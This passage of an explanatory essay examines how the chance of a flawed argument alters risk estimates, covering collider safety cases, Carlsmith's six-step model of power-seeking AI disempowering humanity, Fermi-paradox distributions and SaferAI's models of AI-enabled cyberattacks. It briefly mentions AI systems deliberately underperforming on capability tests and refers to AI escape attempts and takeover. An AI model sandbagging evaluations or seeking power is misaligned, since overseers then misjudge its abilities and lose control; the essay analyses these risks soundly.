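or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Even a report that calls the catastrophe impossible leaves the total at one in a million.

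The chance that the report contains a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite a study of biomedical journals, which had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

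The risk given a flaw is harder to estimate, and the formula does not help with it. If an argument fails, we fall back on what we would have believed without it, so someone who would still have put the risk at one in a billion can keep the report's figure, however likely a flaw is. The formula is therefore mostly useful for identifying the risk given a flaw as the number people need to argue about.

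Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. This is possible, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. Another is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Their own argument might also be flawed, but even if there were a 90 per cent chance that we should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

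### Flaws of theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely a flaw is, it helps to ask where one could be. Suppose astronomers want to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Their theory is Newton's account of gravity. Their model applies it to particular bodies, so they have to decide which planets to include and what positions and masses to give them. Then they have to do the calculation correctly. Ord and his co-authors require only that the theory and the model be adequate for the purpose, as Parker does. If *T* and *M* mean that they are, and *C* means that the calculation is correct, then

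*P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)*.

If, to use made-up values, the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the model 99 per cent and the calculation 99.9 per cent, the argument has a 98.8 per cent chance of being sound. Most of the remaining 1.2 per cent comes from the model, so rechecking the arithmetic would help little. Structural errors are flaws in the model or the theory, and they can be present even when the calculation is perfect.

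However, calculation errors are common enough to matter. Studies suggest that about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and his co-authors think it is not unreasonable to assume a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

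Two of their historical examples rely on disputed explanations of Kelvin's error and the Castle Bravo test, but the formula does not depend on either explanation. By their own definitions, Kelvin's omission of convection was a flaw in his model rather than in his theory.

### Colliders and the end of the world

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders, which smash particles together at very high energies. Some people feared that a collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could destroy the Earth by converting ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

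A 1999 analysis used this reasoning, in about 30 steps, to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. Even if the risk given an error were only one in a million, errors would contribute 3 in a billion, more than the analysis's upper limit.

The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the Los Alamos calculation about igniting the atmosphere. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a higher risk, so P(X | not A) has to average over harmless flaws like this one as well as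 dangerous ones.

In 2008 the main worry was that the new Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with several layers of argument:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth has survived.
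- If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

A disaster requires every layer to fail. If three layers each had an independent one in a hundred chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. The layers rely on some of the same physics, so the protection is probably smaller, but using several layers is still a better way to reduce the risk of a flaw than making a single argument more precise.

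Ord and his co-authors then ask how reliable the whole safety case would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the Earth had about 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must not exceed 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think nobody could claim a probability that low without a substantive argument, and that the safety report should not be the final word.

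A physicist could reply that a flawed safety argument is no reason to expect a disaster, since most unanalysed processes are harmless. This is a good reason to think the risk given a flaw is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is below 0.15 per cent. It certainly can't support the probability of below 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano mentioned in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw were each one in a million, the overall risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times that figure.

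### When a model predicts near-certain doom

The formula gives a weighted average of P(X | A) and P(X | not A), so the answer always lies between them. It therefore raises very low estimates and, as Ord and his co-authors note, lowers very high ones. The 30 per cent chance of a flaw in the lower rows of this table is made up, but it seems modest for models of AI, because nobody has yet observed what they describe.

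| Model's estimate | Chance of a flaw | Risk given a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 10% | 72% |

Someone with a seemingly flawless argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone should therefore be less than almost certain of that conclusion. In the last row, the chance of survival is 1 per cent in the model but 28 per cent after allowing for a possible flaw. A 5 per cent risk estimate can move up or down, but it moves far only if a flaw is likely and the risk given a flaw is very different from 5 per cent.

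### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known probability tree for AI catastrophe, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gave a moderate figure of this kind. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which humanity permanently loses control to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. By "existential catastrophe" he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so people might survive one.

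| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best people at tasks that bring power. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
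| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Raising steps 3 and 5 from 40 to 57 per cent each is enough to double the product of the steps. He had already called his numbers unstable. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and using low and high values for each step gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

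**Correlated steps.** Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so their product is exact whether or not the steps are related. Critics of such trees object that multiplying the steps treats them as independent, but his method doesn't assume this. It can still go wrong if people don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have already happened.

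Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20 per cent chance. The chance that all three happen is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26 per cent. Each step considered alone has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying these gives only 12.5 per cent. To get the right answer by multiplying, each step's probability must assume that the earlier steps happened. Because those steps make the hard case more likely, the probabilities rise from 50 to 68 and then 76 per cent. Carlsmith makes this kind of adjustment, saying that his estimate for step 4 is much higher because he assumes that steps 2 and 3 hold, but nobody can check whether he raised it enough.

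**Missing paths.** A catastrophe could happen even if one of the six steps didn't. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that don't meet the definition in step 1 might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepts that the product of the six probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two. Since the probability that at least one step fails is about 95 per cent, this assumes a risk of 1 or 2 per cent in those cases. A reader who thinks that risk is higher, say 10 per cent, would get a total of about 15 per cent. Carlsmith deliberately excludes people who misuse AI, and misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power, so even a corrected total would not cover all the risk from AI.

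**Too many steps.** People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Six steps at 80 per cent give 26 per cent, but 20 steps at 80 per cent give about 1 per cent. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". To check for it, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three steps, which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the product was again about 5 per cent. He also restated it as a series of ways things could go well, and got about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

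These checks are weak, as he admits, because he already had the six steps in mind and was trying to be consistent. For a stronger check, a different person would need to fill in the shorter version without seeing the longer one. But using fewer steps can also mislead, because readers of a short argument can overlook how many things have to happen. Some outcomes require many things to go wrong, and their probability should be low.

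Carlsmith also had doubts about his argument as a whole. He thought that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He says he tried to allow for these doubts in his numbers. A reader who applies the flawed-argument formula to his 5 per cent therefore risks counting some of them twice.

### Point estimates and distributions

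Carlsmith's headline calculation uses a single number for each step. A debate about aliens shows how misleading this can be. People often estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying several uncertain factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. Many of these estimates are large, so it is puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) attributes the paradox to point estimates, which treat very uncertain numbers as if they were known. In the paper's toy example, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, so its average is 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives a chance per star of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the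 chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

A computer can now draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine, and repeat this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The galaxy is empty in 21.45 per cent of the runs. In many runs several factors are small at once, and then even 100 billion stars may not be enough.

Sandberg and colleagues found the same effect when they combined randomly chosen values from published estimates. The average number of civilisations was 53 million, but the median was only 100, and there was a 30 per cent probability that the expected number was below one.

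Bates applied this method to AI risk in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay posted online under the name Froolow. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent. But Bates mainly argues that averages mislead when uncertainty is this wide, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

The AI case differs from the alien one. In the toy example, the average number of civilisations is 100 with either method. Only the chance of there being none changes, because it depends on billions of stars that share the same unknown factors. (A shared flaw had the same effect on the 200 escape attempts in the data centre.) The chance of a single AI catastrophe, by contrast, is an average over everything we are unsure of. Replacing each step's average probability with a range leaves the overall probability unchanged if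 the steps' probabilities vary independently, but raises it if they rise and fall together, as in the example of hard and easy control.

How, then, can a best estimate be so low? In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers argued about how to average. One option is the ordinary average of the probabilities. Another is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives much less weight to a few high values. Suppose that there are ten equally likely worlds, and that the risk is 1 per cent in nine of them and 60 per cent in the tenth:

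| Summary | Risk |
|---|---|
| Middle value (median) | 1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, as a probability | 1.6% |
| Ordinary average | 6.9% |

(These numbers were chosen to match Bates's result and don't come from the essay.) In this example, we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. But if 1,000 civilisations were in our position, we should expect 69 to suffer the catastrophe, so anyone who must act without knowing which world this is faces a risk of 6.9 per cent. One commenter thought that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, with a number of exceptions. Uncertainty about which world we live in seems to be one of them, because the formula for total probability requires the ordinary average.

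Bates's distribution is still useful. In the example, finding out which world we are in would show either that the danger is slight or that it is more likely than not to happen, and those call for very different policies. But the method varies only the numbers in the tree, so it doesn't account for the tree having the wrong branches.

### Quantitative models of AI misuse

The organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate AI risks the way nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and each success causes 200,000 dollars of damage, the expected harm is 10 million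 dollars a year. If AI increased each of the four factors by half, the harm would be about five times as large.

Experts estimate a range for each factor, first without AI and then with an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. The methodology's developers argue that this allows overall conclusions with high confidence. However, the simulation accounts for errors in the numbers much better than for errors in the model's structure. For example, it varies the chance of success and the number of attackers separately, though a more promising type of attack should attract more criminals. Suppose success rates of 2 and 8 per cent are equally likely and would attract 50 and 150 groups respectively. Multiplying the averages gives 5 successes per round of attempts, but the true average is 6.5.

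The standard way to allow for paths that a model leaves out is to add a "leak" term, the probability that an attack succeeds by an unlisted route. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledges that some paths are missing. Leaving out the leak matters most when the listed paths rarely work. If two paths each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the total is about 0.2 per cent, but a leak of 1 per cent would raise it to about 1.2 per cent. If each path works half the time, the same leak barely changes the total.

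SaferAI tested one cybersecurity reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that experts notice bad numbers, but it doesn't show that they would notice a path missing from the model.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk for seven of them and reduced it for two, espionage by highly capable states and ransomware against large companies. The reductions were partly an artefact of how the team made the estimates. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. The language models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but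 they also gave narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI.

A narrower range can lower the average even when the typical attack gets worse. Suppose an attack without AI usually costs $1 million but one time in 20 costs $100 million, for an average of about $6 million. If an estimator predicts that AI will double the usual damage to $2 million but leaves out the rare disaster, the estimated average falls to $2 million. Where Murray's team could compare the two kinds of estimator, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger.

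Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. This is sensible, though a ranking can also be wrong if an omission affects some attacks more than others. The models ignore how defenders would respond and assume that criminals can get around an AI system's safeguards, which probably makes the risk look too high. But they also omit new kinds of attack and handle rare, enormous losses poorly, which makes it look too low.

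Every such model could share the same error, because the estimates rely on tests of what AI systems can do, and testers may underestimate a system if they don't try hard enough or if it deliberately underperforms. SaferAI has not yet included this error in its methodology, but predicts that it would outweigh every other factor. The flawed-argument formula could account for it. If a model's risk estimate is 1 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the tests missed abilities that would raise the risk to 10 per cent, the total risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent.

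These questions now affect regulation, since the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI emphasises systematic risk modelling, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The systemic risks the Code covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SaferAI designed the paper's method for all of these risks but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

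SaferAI hopes that such models will help regulators set limits on risk, as in aviation, where American rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator who sets such a limit for AI has to decide whether it applies to the model's figure or to the total risk, which includes the chance that the model is flawed. Suppose the limit is one in a million a year and a developer's model gives a risk of one in ten million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is flawed, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the total is about one in 100,000, ten times the limit.

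Aviation regulators can compare their calculations with experience, since 10,000 aircraft in constant flight would log a billion hours in about 11 years. Cybercrime models may be testable in a similar way. One of SaferAI's models predicts a large rise in certain ransomware attacks once AI systems master a particular benchmark, and security firms should be able to see whether that happens. A model of permanent loss of control can't be checked this way, so its users depend much more on judging how likely the model is to be wrong and how bad things would be if it were.
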